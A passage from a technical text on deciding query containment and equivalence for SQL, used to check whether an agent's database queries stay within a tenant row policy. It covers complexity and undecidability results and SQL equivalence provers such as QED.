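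In *Equivalence Among Relational Expressions with the Union and Difference Operations* (1978), Sagiv and Yannakakis extended the theory to unions in this explicit form and showed that equivalence is NP-complete even in very restricted cases. *Bag Query Containment and Information Theory* (Abo Khamis, Kolaitis and colleagues, 2021) also lists containment of unions as NP-complete under set semantics. So checking a list of alternatives takes little more computation than checking one query.

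The check becomes harder when the alternatives are nested inside the query. A condition with 20 brackets joined by `AND`, each containing two alternatives, is short to write but expands into over a million branches. *Equivalences Among Relational Expressions with the Union and Difference Operators* (Sagiv and Yannakakis, 1980) showed that equivalence for this more compact form is complete for a harder class, $\Pi_2^p$, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Problems in $\Pi_2^p$ have the form "for every X there is a Y that passes a quick test". Here X is a branch of $Q$, and Y is a homomorphism from some branch of $P$.

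The difficulty of checking containment depends on whether the policy $P$ or the query $Q$ has nested alternatives. Arenas and colleagues show that containment is still NP-complete if only $P$ has them, because the check can guess the right branch of $P$ together with the homomorphism. If $Q$ has them, the check must cover every branch of $Q$. An organisation can therefore write its policy in whatever form is convenient, but it should set a time limit for checking agents' queries with many nested `OR`s and have the check return "unknown" if it reaches that limit.

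### Conditions with "less than" and "not equal"

Conditions such as `amount < 60` cause no difficulty when they appear only in the agent's query. They can only remove rows from its result, so they never make a safe query unsafe. They can make an otherwise unsafe query safe by forcing a column to have a particular value. For example, `tenant >= 7 AND tenant <= 7` forces the tenant to be 7, and so does `tenant > 6 AND tenant < 8` if tenant numbers are integers. The check has to find these values before it builds the canonical database.

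A policy with comparisons of its own is harder to check. Suppose that the shop grants access to small and large orders separately, and that the agent is working for a manager who has both permissions:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE tenant = 7 AND amount <= 60
UNION
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE tenant = 7 AND amount > 60
```

The agent runs `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE tenant = 7`. The query is safe because every amount falls under one of the permissions. But neither branch alone contains the query, so the branch-by-branch test wrongly rejects it. The result on a canonical database depends on whether the new value for the amount is above or below 60.

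The remedy is to try every possible arrangement of the values in $Q$ and the constants in both queries from smallest to largest, including ties. With one amount and the constant 60, there are three arrangements: the amount is below 60, equal to it or above it. The check builds a canonical database for each arrangement that the conditions in $Q$ allow and runs the whole policy on it. All three pass here. If the first permission had used `amount < 60`, the arrangement with a tie would fail, and the counterexample would be an order with an amount of exactly 60. For integer columns, the check also discards arrangements that no integer can satisfy, such as a value strictly between 6 and 7.

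A counterexample is still no larger than the query, but three values have 13 arrangements and ten have 102,247,563. Klug showed in the 1980s that containment of conjunctive queries with order comparisons lies in $\Pi_2^p$, and van der Meyden later proved that it is complete for that class. The "for every" now ranges over the arrangements. A checker can ignore the position of any value that the policy never compares, which in practice removes most arrangements.

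The problem is no easier in theory when the only comparisons allowed are "equal" and "not equal". *Containment of Conjunctive Queries with Negative Information over Semirings* (Badia, Noguera and colleagues, 2026) lists this case as $\Pi_2^p$-complete too, for single queries and for unions. The check only has to consider which values are equal, not their order. The branch-by-branch test fails for unions with "not equal", although the 2022 draft of Arenas and colleagues' textbook states that it still works. For example, a policy that permits orders with `amount = 60` and orders with `amount <> 60` permits every order, although neither part does so alone. The textbook's complexity result still holds, because the check can try all branches of the policy on each arrangement of values.

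### Using the constraints

So far the check has considered all database instances, including those the database system would reject. Suppose the designers add a foreign key from (`customer`, `tenant`) in `orders` to (`id`, `tenant`) in `customers`, so that an order and its customer must share a tenant. The agent's join with the filter `customers.tenant = 7` is then safe, and its canonical database no longer counts as a counterexample because it violates the new rule.

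The chase is a procedure that repairs the canonical database until it satisfies the constraints. It makes only changes that the constraints force, and it uses two kinds of step. If a key says that two rows must be the same, the chase merges them by making their values equal. If a foreign key says that a row must exist, the chase adds it, with new variables for the unknown columns. Here is the whole chase for the agent's join:

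| Step | Rows in `orders` | Rows in `customers` | Row that $P$ must return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $(i, t, c, a)$ | $(c, 7, e)$ | $(i, t, c, a)$ |
| The foreign key adds a customer | $(i, t, c, a)$ | $(c, 7, e)$, $(c, t, e')$ | $(i, t, c, a)$ |
| The key on `id` merges the two customers | $(i, 7, c, a)$ | $(c, 7, e)$ | $(i, 7, c, a)$ |

The two customer rows have the same `id`, so they must agree on everything else, which makes $t$ equal to 7. The constraints require no further changes. The policy query returns $(i, 7, c, a)$, so containment holds on every instance that satisfies the constraints.

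The proof is almost the same as before. When the chase ends, its result satisfies the constraints, so $P$ must have a match in it if $Q$ is contained in $P$. The result also maps into every permitted instance in which $Q$ has a match, because each chase step adds or merges only what the constraints require. A homomorphism from $P$ into the chased query therefore gives a match for $P$ in each of those instances.

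The chase can also fail, for example when the agent asks for orders with `orders.tenant = 8` whose customer has `customers.tenant = 7`, because it would have to make 8 equal to 7. No permitted instance contains such an order, so the query always returns nothing and is contained in every policy.

Foreign keys can matter even when no values merge. Suppose the policy joins `orders` to `customers` and permits only tenant 7's orders that have a matching customer. The agent's query `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE tenant = 7` has a canonical database with one order and no customers, so the policy query returns nothing on that database. Applying the foreign key adds the missing customer, and the check accepts the query. This step is valid because no column in the example can be null. SQL does not enforce a foreign key on a row where the referring column is null, so if the schema allows orders without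 a customer, the check must not add one.

### When the chase ends

Keys are a special case of functional dependencies, which say that the values in some columns determine the values in others. Foreign keys are a special case of inclusion dependencies, which say that the values in some columns must also occur in certain columns of another table or the same one. How far the chase can decide containment of conjunctive queries depends on the mixture:

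| Constraints | Does the chase always end? | Is containment decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| Functional dependencies only | Yes, in polynomial time | Yes, NP-complete |
| Inclusion dependencies only | No | Yes, PSPACE-complete |
| Both, without cycles that create new values | Yes | Yes |
| Both, in any combination | No | No |

Arenas and colleagues' textbook covers the results for each kind of dependency on its own. With functional dependencies only, each chase step reduces the number of different values, so the chase must stop. The order of the steps doesn't affect the result.

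Inclusion dependencies add rows, and each new row may require another. Suppose that `customers` has a column `referred_by`, which must hold the `id` of a row in that table. The chase gives a customer a referrer, then gives that referrer a referrer, and so on forever. Containment is still decidable, because an algorithm can guess the chase in layers, keeping at most about as many rows at a time as $P$ has atoms and discarding those it no longer needs. This takes only polynomial memory, which puts the problem in PSPACE, although it may take exponential time. The method also relies on a theorem that, with inclusion dependencies alone, containment on all finite instances is equivalent to containment on all instances, including infinite ones.

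That theorem fails when the constraints also include keys. Suppose the designers declare `referred_by` unique, so that no customer refers more than one person. Every customer has a different referrer, so in a finite table every customer must also have referred somebody. A query for all customers is therefore contained in a query for customers who have made a referral. The chase starts with one customer and adds an endless chain of referrers, but it never adds anyone whom the original customer referred. Its counterexample to the containment is infinite, so no real database can hold it.

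In the 1980s, Mitchell and, independently, Chandra and Vardi proved that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary set of functional and inclusion dependencies implies another dependency. This also rules out a general algorithm for query containment under such dependencies, because checking whether an inclusion dependency follows can be turned into a containment question. Every value in one column must occur in another exactly when a query that returns the first column is contained in a query that also joins it to the second.

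Many schemas avoid the problem. Weak acyclicity, a condition due to Fagin, Kolaitis, Miller and Popa, is enough to guarantee that the chase ends, whatever keys the schema has. To check it, one draws an arrow from each referring column to the column it refers to, and a special arrow from each referring column to every other column of the target table, where the chase would invent new values. The schema is weakly acyclic if no cycle contains a special arrow. In the shop database, all arrows lead from `orders` to `customers`, so there are no cycles and the condition holds. Adding the column `referred_by` breaks it, because a special arrow then leads from that column back to itself.

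A check can still use constraints for which the chase may run forever. Each step is valid in every permitted instance, so if the policy query returns the expected row after 50 steps, containment holds and the check can stop and accept. If the row has not appeared by some limit, the check returns "unknown".

The check can also leave out the constraints that cause the trouble. This can't make an unsafe query pass, because it only adds database instances on which the query must be contained in the policy. It may produce a counterexample that the omitted constraints forbid, so the check should test any counterexample against them before reporting the query as unsafe.

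## Where containment and equivalence become undecidable

The containment test covers queries built from joins, alternatives and comparisons, but agents also write queries that find customers with no orders, follow chains of referrals, call functions, or add up columns in which duplicates count. Each of these features can make containment or equivalence undecidable, though simple uses of them often remain decidable.

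### Negation

Suppose the company adds a table `parcels` with a key `id` and a column `order_id`, which refers to `orders`. One order may go out in several parcels. The agent wants tenant 7's customers whose orders have all shipped, so it asks for customers with no order that has no parcel:

```
SELECT * FROM customers AS c
WHERE c.tenant = 7 AND NOT EXISTS (
  SELECT * FROM orders AS o
  WHERE o.customer = c.id AND NOT EXISTS (
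    SELECT * FROM parcels AS p WHERE p.order_id = o.id))
```

With joins and nested `NOT EXISTS`, SQL can express anything that first-order logic can, the logic of "and", "or", "not", "there is" and "for every". Around 1950, the mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary sentence of this logic is true in some finite structure. A lecture in the University of Washington's *Finite Model Theory* (2025) applies this result to databases by treating structures as databases and formulas as queries. No algorithm can therefore decide whether an arbitrary query returns a row on at least one database. This matters in practice, according to Pichler's *Trakhtenbrot's Theorem* (2011), because a database system could save running time by replacing a query that never returns a row with an empty result.

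One proof uses Post's correspondence problem, a puzzle played with a set of tiles that each have one string on top and another below. The player lines up tiles, using each as often as needed, so that the top and bottom strings spell the same word. With the tiles 0 over 01 and 11 over 1, placing the first before the second spells 011 on both top and bottom. Some sets have no solution, and no algorithm can determine for every set whether it has one.

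For any set of tiles, one can write a query that reads the database as a proposed solution. A table `letters` stores the word with one row per letter, the number of the next letter, and marks that show where the top and bottom string of each tile begin. The query returns a row only if everything fits. Most of its conditions begin with "every", and they all have the same double negation as the parcel query. This one requires every letter except the last, which has 0 as its next letter, to have a successor:

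```
NOT EXISTS (SELECT * FROM letters AS a
  WHERE a.next <> 0 AND NOT EXISTS (
    SELECT * FROM letters AS b WHERE b.id = a.next))
```

The other conditions require the letters to match the tiles and the tiles to come in the same order above and below. The query returns a row on some instance exactly when the puzzle has a solution. An algorithm that decided whether queries ever return a row would therefore decide whether any such puzzle has a solution, which no algorithm can do. This also holds for the shop's own schema, because the pairs of `customer` and `amount` in `orders` can represent any network of points and arrows, and one such network can encode the puzzle.

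The result carries over directly to equivalence and containment. A query never returns a row exactly if it is equivalent to one with the condition `1 = 0`, and also exactly if it is contained in that query. The row policy is affected as well, even though it is only one line long. Take a query of the form

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE tenant = 8 AND ( ... )
```

where the brackets hold the conditions of a puzzle. The tenant 7 agent can run it safely only if the puzzle has no solution. However, an agent doing honest work has no reason to write such a query, so a guard loses little by rejecting it. The parcel query is no problem, because its condition `c.tenant = 7` settles the matter whatever the rest means.

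Containment is still decidable if negation is not nested and the policy has no negation. Suppose the agent's query $Q$ has joins and some `NOT EXISTS` conditions, with no further negation inside them, and on some instance it returns a row that the policy does not. If we delete everything except the rows that $Q$ joined to produce that row, and the rows these refer to through foreign keys, $Q$ still returns it, because deleting rows can't make an unnested `NOT EXISTS` condition false. The policy still does not return it, because deleting rows never adds to the result of a query without negation. If the foreign keys form no cycle, the remaining instance has a limited size, so a check can decide containment by trying all instances up to that limit.

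This covers a question such as "which customers have never ordered?", but not the parcel query with its two layers. Badia and colleagues list another decidable case, in which both queries may require that a table not contain a particular row, with all its columns specified. Containment is then $\Pi_2^p$-complete if the number of columns per table has a fixed limit. Otherwise, it takes up to exponential time on a nondeterministic machine.

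### Searching for a difference and proving there is none

For queries with nested negation, as for SQL as a whole, a search can find a difference whenever two queries are not equivalent, but no procedure can confirm every equivalence. Proof systems have the same limit. Because a program can check whether a text is a valid proof, it could go through all texts in order of length and stop at the first valid proof that two queries are equivalent. If every equivalence had a proof, this program would confirm them all, which is impossible. So any system that proves only true statements must miss some equivalent pairs. Adding a missed pair as an axiom lets the system prove that pair equivalent, but the extended system still misses others.

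The reverse is true in ordinary first-order logic, which also allows infinite structures. Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a proof for every statement that is true in all structures, but no search finds every statement that is true in at least one. A prover can still use ordinary logic for databases, since whatever holds in all structures holds in the finite ones, though it will miss facts that hold only because tables are finite, as in the earlier example where unique referrers forced every customer to have referred somebody.

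Undecidability also limits what can be concluded from a failed search for a counterexample. For conjunctive queries without constraints, a counterexample never needs more rows than the query has table references, so a search up to that size is conclusive. For queries with nested negation, no such bound can be computed from the length of the queries, because a check could then decide the question by searching up to the bound. Some pairs of queries therefore differ only on instances too large for any computer to store, although differences between the queries that people and agents write usually show up on very small ones.

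### Recursive queries

SQL can follow chains of any length with `WITH RECURSIVE`. Suppose again that `customers` has a column `referred_by` with the `id` of another customer. This query lists everyone whom customer 10 brought to the shop, directly or through others:

```
WITH RECURSIVE chain AS (
  SELECT id, tenant FROM customers
  WHERE id = 10 AND tenant = 7
  UNION
  SELECT c.id, c.tenant FROM customers AS c
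  JOIN chain ON c.referred_by = chain.id
            AND c.tenant = chain.tenant)
SELECT * FROM chain
```

The first part puts customer 10 into `chain`. The database then repeats the second part, which adds customers referred by someone already in `chain`, until nothing new appears. Theorists study such queries in Datalog, a language with recursion but no negation or arithmetic.

The query is equivalent to a union of infinitely many branches: one for no referral, one for a single referral, one for two in a row, and so on. It satisfies the policy if every branch does. In the 1990s, Surajit Chaudhuri and Moshe Vardi proved that checking this is decidable if the policy is a union of conjunctive queries. The branches all consist of the same few pieces. As the algorithm extends a branch, it only has to store which parts of the policy already have a match and where they connect to the rest, and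 there are finitely many possibilities for that. The worst-case running time is doubly exponential.

For the tenant policy, the algorithm needs to store very little. The first part of the query sets the tenant to 7, and the second part copies the tenant from a row already in `chain`, so every row in `chain` has tenant 7. Without the condition `c.tenant = chain.tenant`, the second part already gives a counterexample, a customer of tenant 8 whom customer 10 referred.

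This depends on the policy being simple. Some organisations have recursive policies, such as "a manager may see the records of everyone below them in the hierarchy". Shmueli (1993), in *Equivalence of Datalog Queries Is Undecidable*, proved that no algorithm decides containment or equivalence when both queries may be recursive. A standard argument uses context-free grammars, the kind used to define the syntax of programming languages. A table can store a string as a path, with one letter on each step, and a recursive query can return the two ends of every path whose letters obey a given grammar. For example, the grammar might require some opening brackets followed by equally many closing ones. The query for one grammar is contained in the query for another exactly if the second grammar allows every string that the first allows, and no algorithm can decide this for arbitrary grammars.

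Recursion and negation make different questions undecidable. Shmueli notes that it is easy to decide whether a Datalog query, which can be recursive, ever returns a row. When queries can contain nested negation, no algorithm can decide even this for every query.

### Queries that compute

A Datalog query always finishes because it uses only values already in the database, and finitely many values can form only finitely many different rows. The recursive part of an SQL query can also create new values, for example with `n + 1` or by concatenating two strings, so there is no limit to how many rows it can add.

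This makes SQL Turing-complete, so a query can carry out any computation that a program can. Each row of the recursive table records one step of a simple simulated computer: the step number, the current state, and the memory contents as text. The recursive part reads the latest row, uses a `CASE` expression to choose the next instruction, and adds a row for the next step. If the final part of the query returns every tenant's orders once the state is "halted", the query is safe exactly when the simulated program never halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts.

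Knowing the data doesn't help with queries that simulate a computer, because such a query may run forever on a known instance, even an empty database. By contrast, a query with joins and negation always finishes on a given instance, so a guard that had the rows could run the query and check the result. The search for differences also becomes weaker, because if one query finishes and the other seems not to, the search cannot confirm that the second will never stop. It can still find an instance on which both queries finish with different results.

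User-defined functions have the same effect without recursion. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, says that no algorithm can decide any property of what arbitrary programs compute, unless all programs have the property or none do. Suppose someone has written a function `flag` that first runs some other program to the end and then returns true. The query

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE tenant = 7 OR flag(id)
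```

returns other tenants' orders exactly if the other program halts.

A guard can avoid the problem by treating the function as unknown and accepting the query only if it would be safe whatever the function returned. It would reject the query above but accept the same query with `AND` in place of `OR`, provided that `flag` cannot change data. This guard makes no dangerous errors, and the only safe queries it rejects are those whose safety depends on the function's code.

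### Counting duplicates

The features so far add something to conjunctive queries. Duplicates cause difficulties even for plain joins. Suppose order 1, with an amount of 50, went out in two parcels, and the shop has to refund all orders that shipped. The agent lists the amounts, intending to add them up:

```
SELECT o.amount FROM orders AS o
JOIN parcels AS p ON p.order_id = o.id
WHERE o.tenant = 7
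```

The result contains 50 twice, once for each parcel, so the refund total is 100. A second query, `SELECT amount FROM orders WHERE tenant = 7`, returns 50 once. Under set semantics, the agent's query is contained in the second query because every amount it returns is the amount of one of tenant 7's orders. Under bag semantics, it is not contained, because no row may occur more often in the agent's result than in the second query's result.

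Adding `DISTINCT` would correct the total here but make it wrong elsewhere, because two different orders of 50 would count as one. The right version keeps one row per order and uses `WHERE EXISTS` to check only whether a parcel exists.

*Bag Containment of Join-On-Free Queries* (Konstantinidis and Mogavero, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of bag semantics. Under bag-set semantics, only the query result may contain duplicates, while under bag-bag semantics the stored tables may contain them too. All tables in the shop database have keys, so bag-set semantics applies. The number of copies of a result row is then the number of matches that produce it, which is what SQL's `COUNT(*)` with `GROUP BY` returns.

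Chaudhuri and Vardi showed in 1993 that two conjunctive queries are equivalent under bag semantics exactly when they are isomorphic, meaning that renaming the variables of one produces the other. Badia and colleagues list this problem as equal in difficulty to deciding whether two graphs have the same structure. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for that, but it is rarely difficult for graphs as small as a query. The 1993 theorem assumes no constraints. With constraints, a join from `orders` to `customers` on the customer's `id` adds an atom to the query but doesn't change how many times each row appears in the result, because each order has exactly one customer. A checker should therefore use the keys and foreign keys to remove such joins before it compares the queries.

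Under set semantics, a test for equivalence is also a test for containment, because $Q$ is contained in $P$ exactly when $Q$ is equivalent to the intersection of $Q$ and $P$ (Gatterbauer, *Principles of scalable data management*, university course). For conjunctive queries, joining the two gives their intersection. This method fails under bag semantics, because a join multiplies the numbers of copies, while an intersection takes the smaller number.

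Two quick tests settle many cases of bag containment. Bag containment implies set containment, so if there is no homomorphism from $P$ to $Q$, the answer is no. If some homomorphism from $P$ to $Q$ reaches every variable of $Q$, the answer is yes, because different matches of $Q$ lead to different matches of $P$. In the refund example, the only homomorphism does not reach the variable for the parcel, so neither test gives an answer.

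### Containment as arithmetic

Between these two tests, bag containment becomes a question about numbers. Chaudhuri and Vardi gave an example in 1993, which translates to the shop as follows. The first query returns pairs of customers together with one order from each:

```
SELECT x.id, z.id
FROM customers AS x, customers AS z, orders AS u, orders AS v
WHERE u.customer = x.id AND v.customer = z.id
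```

The second query has the condition `u.customer = v.customer` instead, so its two orders come from any one customer, who need not be `x` or `z`. If each customer $c$ has placed $n_c$ orders, the first query returns the pair $(x, z)$ exactly $n_x n_z$ times, and the second returns it $\sum_c n_c^2$ times. The product $n_x n_z is never greater than the square of the larger count, which is a term in the sum, so the first query is contained in the second. No homomorphism from the second query reaches every variable of the first, so the quick test does not detect the containment. Chaudhuri and Vardi stated the containment without giving an algorithm to establish it, and Konstantinidis and Mogavero supplied one for a class of queries that includes this pair.

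Yannis Ioannidis and Raghu Ramakrishnan proved in 1995 that the arithmetic makes containment undecidable for unions. Their proof used Diophantine problems, which are questions about whole-number solutions of polynomial equations and inequalities. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution. This settled the tenth problem on David Hilbert's 1900 list.

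A simple equation shows the idea. Is there a whole number $x$ with $x^2 = 2$? There is none exactly if $(x^2 - 2)^2$ is at least 1 for every $x$. Multiplying out and moving the negative term to the other side gives

$$4x^2 + 1 \le x^4 + 4 \quad \text{for every } x = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$$

Both sides are now sums of products, which SQL can build. Let $x$ be the number of orders with an amount of 1. Joining these orders with themselves, without a join condition, returns $x^2$ rows:

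```
SELECT 1 FROM orders AS a, orders AS b
WHERE a.amount = 1 AND b.amount = 1
```

`UNION ALL` keeps duplicates, so it adds such results together. The left side becomes four copies of this query plus one constant row, and the right side becomes a join of four uses of `orders` plus four constant rows. The left query is contained in the right one exactly if the inequality holds for all $x$, which it does. Orders with an amount of 2 can represent a second unknown, orders with an amount of 3 a third, and so on. A general test for bag containment of unions could therefore decide whether any given Diophantine equation has a solution.

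The comparison with polynomials also explains why equivalence stays easy. Two polynomials that agree on all whole numbers have the same coefficients, so we can check whether they are equal by comparing them term by term. There is no such test for whether one polynomial is always at least as large as another.

Allowing "not equal" conditions also makes bag containment undecidable, even for single conjunctive queries. T. S. Jayram, Phokion Kolaitis and Erik Vee proved this in 2006 by reduction from another Diophantine problem. Under set semantics, containment is decidable for both extensions.

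### The open case

According to Badia and colleagues, nobody knew in October 2026 whether bag containment is decidable for plain conjunctive queries, which have neither unions nor "not equal", though the question had been open for 33 years. Nobody had found either a method that confirms containment whenever it holds or a bound on the size of the smallest counterexample.

Researchers have looked for the smallest extensions of the problem that are undecidable. Marcinkowski and Orda (2025), in *Bag Semantics Conjunctive Query Containment. Four Small Steps Towards Undecidability*, proved that no algorithm can decide whether a linear function of one query's count always stays below another query's count. The original question is similar but compares the counts themselves.

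Others have connected the problem to information theory. The entropy $H$ of a random choice measures, in bits, how uncertain its outcome is. A choice among $N$ outcomes has entropy at most $\log_2 N$, which it reaches when all outcomes are equally likely. So we can show that a query has at least $N$ matches by constructing a random choice among its matches whose entropy is at least $\log_2 N$.

Take the two queries about pairs of customers again, for a fixed pair who have both placed orders. Choose one of $x$'s orders, $u$, and one of $z$'s orders, $v$, at random. Together they are a random match of the first query, with entropy $H(u,v) = \log_2(n_x n_z)$. For the second query, we can choose two orders of $x$ independently, with entropy $2H(u)$, or two orders of $z$, with entropy $2H(v)$. The second query has enough matches because

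$$H(u,v) \le \max\big(2H(u),\, 2H(v)\big)$$

holds for any random $u$ and $v$, since the entropy of a pair is never more than the sum of the two separate entropies.

Abo Khamis and colleagues proved that this method is complete when the containing query is acyclic. In that case, containment holds exactly when a certain inequality of this form holds for all random variables, and every such inequality corresponds to a pair of queries. Checking containment and checking these inequalities are therefore either both decidable or both undecidable, and their paper did not settle which. Yashfe (2025), in *On the Recognition Problem for Limits of Entropy Functions*, proved that no algorithm can tell whether a given list of whole numbers is a limit of entropies that actual random variables can have. This related problem concerns single lists, not inequalities that hold for all of them, so the result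 doesn't settle whether containment is decidable.

Containment becomes decidable under some restrictions on either the contained or the containing query. Abo Khamis and colleagues restrict the containing query $P$, which suits a guard because the organisation writes $P$. Their algorithm decides containment in exponential time if the variables of $P$ fall into groups that form a tree, where every two variables in a group occur together and neighbouring groups share at most one variable.

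In September 2026, Konstantinidis and colleagues gave an algorithm for a class that restricts the contained query $Q$ but not $P$. They call $Q$ join-uniform if, in every group of atoms linked by hidden variables (those not in the output), each atom contains all of the group's hidden variables. For example, a query that joins `orders` to `customers` on customer and tenant, and returns the order's `id` and amount and the customer's email address, is join-uniform because both atoms contain the two hidden variables, customer and tenant. If the query doesn't return the email address, it is no longer join-uniform, because the address is then a hidden variable that only `customers` contains.

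The algorithm builds possible counterexamples from a finite set of row patterns and treats the number of copies of each pattern as an unknown. The count for $Q$ is a single product of unknowns, and the count for $P$ is a polynomial. Suppose the count for $Q$ is $x^2y$ and the count for $P$ is $x^2 + y^2$. The algorithm writes the unknowns as powers of a common base, $x = b^s$ and $y = b^t$, and compares exponents. For large $b$, the product exceeds the polynomial if $2s + t$ is greater than both $2s$ and $2t$, which is true for $s = t = 1$. With $b = 3$, the counts are 27 and 18, so containment fails. If the polynomial were $x^3 + y^3$, a counterexample would need both $t > s$ and $s > t$, so none would exist. This method replaces the difficult Diophantine problem with a system of linear inequalities, which is easy to solve. Real cases need further conditions, because the patterns can overlap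 and some of the polynomial's coefficients can be negative.

The time bound for join-uniform queries is doubly exponential even on a nondeterministic machine, so the result matters more for theory than for checks before execution. *Time to Move on* (2026), which argues for removing duplicates and nulls from query languages, predicts that any algorithm for the general case, which is still open, would be completely impractical.

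### Safety properties that depend on duplicates

The row policy avoids all of this, but several other properties do not:

| Property | Do duplicates matter? |
|---|---|
| Statement type and columns | No. The check looks only at names and commands. |
| Permitted rows | No. Set containment is enough. |
| Equivalence | Yes, if someone counts or adds up the results. |
| Disclosure | Yes. The number of copies can depend on other tenants' rows. |
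| Effect of writes | Sometimes. `INSERT ... SELECT` stores every copy, but `DELETE` removes a row once, however often a subquery finds it. |
| Cost | Yes. The database has to produce and send every copy. |

Checks most need to account for duplicates when they test whether a query is equivalent to an approved one, which is easy to decide for conjunctive queries. The harder problem, bag containment, matters only for rules such as "this query must never return more copies than that one".

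A guard can also make the two semantics coincide by requiring a join query to return the key of every table it uses. Two different matches then always give two different rows, so there are no duplicates to count. In the refund example, the agent would have to return `o.id` and `p.id` along with the amount, and the two rows for order 1 would show that the total counts the order once per parcel.

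## Tools that prove or refute SQL equivalence

Equivalence of SQL queries is undecidable, so developers have built separate practical tools to prove equivalence and to find counterexamples. Research papers often call the provers sound verifiers and the counterexample finders complete verifiers. Their main users so far are developers of query optimizers, the database components that replace queries with faster equivalents. The same tools can compare an agent's query with an approved one.

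Most of these tools leave the hard part to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula with arithmetic true, or shows that there are none. If $x$ must be a whole number with $x > 6$ and $x < 8$, the solver returns 7. If the first condition is changed to $x > 7$, it reports that there is no solution. It may give up or run out of time on difficult formulas.

### Queries as arithmetic

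In 2018, Shumo Chu and colleagues introduced U-expressions, which describe a query as a function from a row to its number of copies in the result. A stored table is such a function too. In the shop database, where keys rule out duplicates, $\text{orders}(r)$ is 1 if the table contains the row $r$ and 0 if it doesn't. SQL operations then become arithmetic on these functions:

| SQL operation | Copies of a row in the result |
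|---|---|
| `WHERE` with a condition $p$ | $f(t) \times [p(t)]$, where $[p(t)]$ is 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise |
| `JOIN` | $f(s) \times g(u)$ for the row that combines $s$ and $u$ |
| `UNION ALL` | $f(t) + g(t)$ |
| `SELECT` of some columns | The sum of $f(s)$ over all rows $s$ with the values $t$ in those columns |
| `DISTINCT` | 1 if $f(t)$ is above 0, otherwise 0 |

Suppose someone has approved the query `SELECT amount FROM orders WHERE tenant = 7`, and the agent writes this one, with a join it doesn't need:

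```
SELECT o.amount FROM orders AS o
JOIN customers AS c ON o.customer = c.id
WHERE o.tenant = 7
```

For any amount $a$, the approved query returns this many copies:

$$f_1(a) = \sum_{o}\, [o.\text{amount} = a] \times [o.\text{tenant} = 7] \times \text{orders}(o)$$

The sum runs over all possible rows $o$, stored or not, but rows that aren't in the table contribute 0. The agent's query has a second sum, over customers:

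$$f_2(a) = \sum_{o} \sum_{c}\, [o.\text{amount} = a] \times [o.\text{tenant} = 7] \times \text{orders}(o) \times \text{customers}(c) \times [c.\text{id} = o.\text{customer}]$$

Only the last two factors mention $c$, so the others can move in front of the inner sum. What remains inside is

$$\sum_{c}\, \text{customers}(c) \times [c.\text{id} = o.\text{customer}]$$

which is the number of customers whose `id` appears in the order. The key on `id` makes this at most 1, and the foreign key makes it at least 1 for every stored order. The inner sum is therefore 1 wherever $\text{orders}(o)$ is not 0, so $f_1(a) = f_2(a)$ for every amount on every permitted instance. On the small instance, both functions give 1 for an amount of 50 and 0 for 90, since the order of 90 belongs to tenant 8.

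If the agent had joined `parcels` instead, the inner sum would count each order's parcels. That number can be 0 or 2, so the proof would correctly fail.

### From Cosette to QED

Treating tables as functions that count copies is older than U-expressions. HoTTSQL (2017) expressed the meaning of SQL this way in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Cosette (2017) added automatic proof search and a separate search for counterexamples. Chu and colleagues' prover, UDP (2018), rewrites two U-expressions into a standard form, then compares them largely symbol by symbol. Wang, Pan and Cheung (2024) point out in *QED* that UDP therefore fails to match the conditions `a + b = 0` and `a = -b`. UDP also doesn't support nulls, so it can't handle outer joins.

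SQLSolver (2023) uses an SMT solver, which can show that two such conditions are equivalent. SMT solvers can't directly handle sums over an unlimited number of rows, so SQLSolver replaces the sums with a looser formula that allows every result the real queries can produce, and possibly others. If this formula has no solution in which the results differ, the queries are equivalent. If it has one, the difference may exist only in the approximation. *Bound to be Complete* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that SQLSolver then cannot determine whether the queries differ and has no counterexample to show.

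Wang and colleagues' prover, QED, first multiplies each expression out into a sum of products. It then removes variables whose values are determined by others. For example, in a join on `o.customer = c.id`, it can remove `c.id` because `o.customer` already gives its value. Finally, it pairs up the products from the two queries and uses an SMT solver to check whether the products in each pair are always equal. The variables may be in a different order in the two products, so QED tries up to 24 orders, although only about 2% of its test cases needed more than the first.

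Aggregates such as `SUM` are more difficult. Adapted to the shop, one of the paper's examples starts with this query for each customer's total:

```
SELECT o.customer, SUM(o.amount) FROM orders AS o
JOIN customers AS c ON o.customer = c.id
GROUP BY o.customer
```

The optimizer changes it to add up the orders before the join:

```
SELECT t.customer, t.total FROM
  (SELECT customer, SUM(amount) AS total
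   FROM orders GROUP BY customer) AS t
JOIN customers AS c ON t.customer = c.id
```

QED treats `SUM` as an unknown function and uses only the fact that equal inputs give equal outputs. The inputs to the two `SUM`s differ when some number $x$ occurs in `orders` but not in `customers`, because the first `SUM` then gets nothing for $x$ and the second gets all of $x$'s amounts. Neither query returns a row for such an $x$, so QED compares the inputs only for values of $x$ for which at least one query returns a row. For those values, the inputs are equal. Earlier provers compared the inputs for every $x$ and failed.

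The method has an obvious limit. A prover that doesn't know what `SUM` does can't show that adding up two subtotals gives the total.

QED has a second algorithm for queries that only filter, join, choose columns and combine results with `UNION ALL`, on tables with or without keys. Provided that the solver can decide the conditions, this algorithm always gives the right answer, so if it fails to prove two queries equivalent, they differ. The proof that the algorithm is correct uses the same fact about polynomials that makes bag equivalence easy for plain joins.

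Wang and colleagues tested QED on query pairs from the optimizer test suites of Calcite, an open-source framework, and CockroachDB. Each pair is a query and the version the optimizer should rewrite it to. QED proved equivalence for 299 of 444 Calcite pairs (67%) and 979 of 1,287 CockroachDB pairs (76%), in under a second on average. SPES, the strongest earlier prover they tested, proved 121 and 325. QED's failures involved operators it doesn't model, the ordering of results, conversions between data types, and cases where the proof depended on what an aggregate function computes.

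A prover can also contain mistakes. Wang and colleagues found that SPES turns a left join with the condition `TRUE` into a cross join, which pairs every row of one table with every row of the other. When the second table is empty, the left join still returns the rows of the first table, with nulls added, but the cross join returns nothing. In the case they describe, the faulty rule only prevented a proof, but a rule of this kind could also lead a prover to judge two queries equivalent when they are not.

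### Searching for a small counterexample

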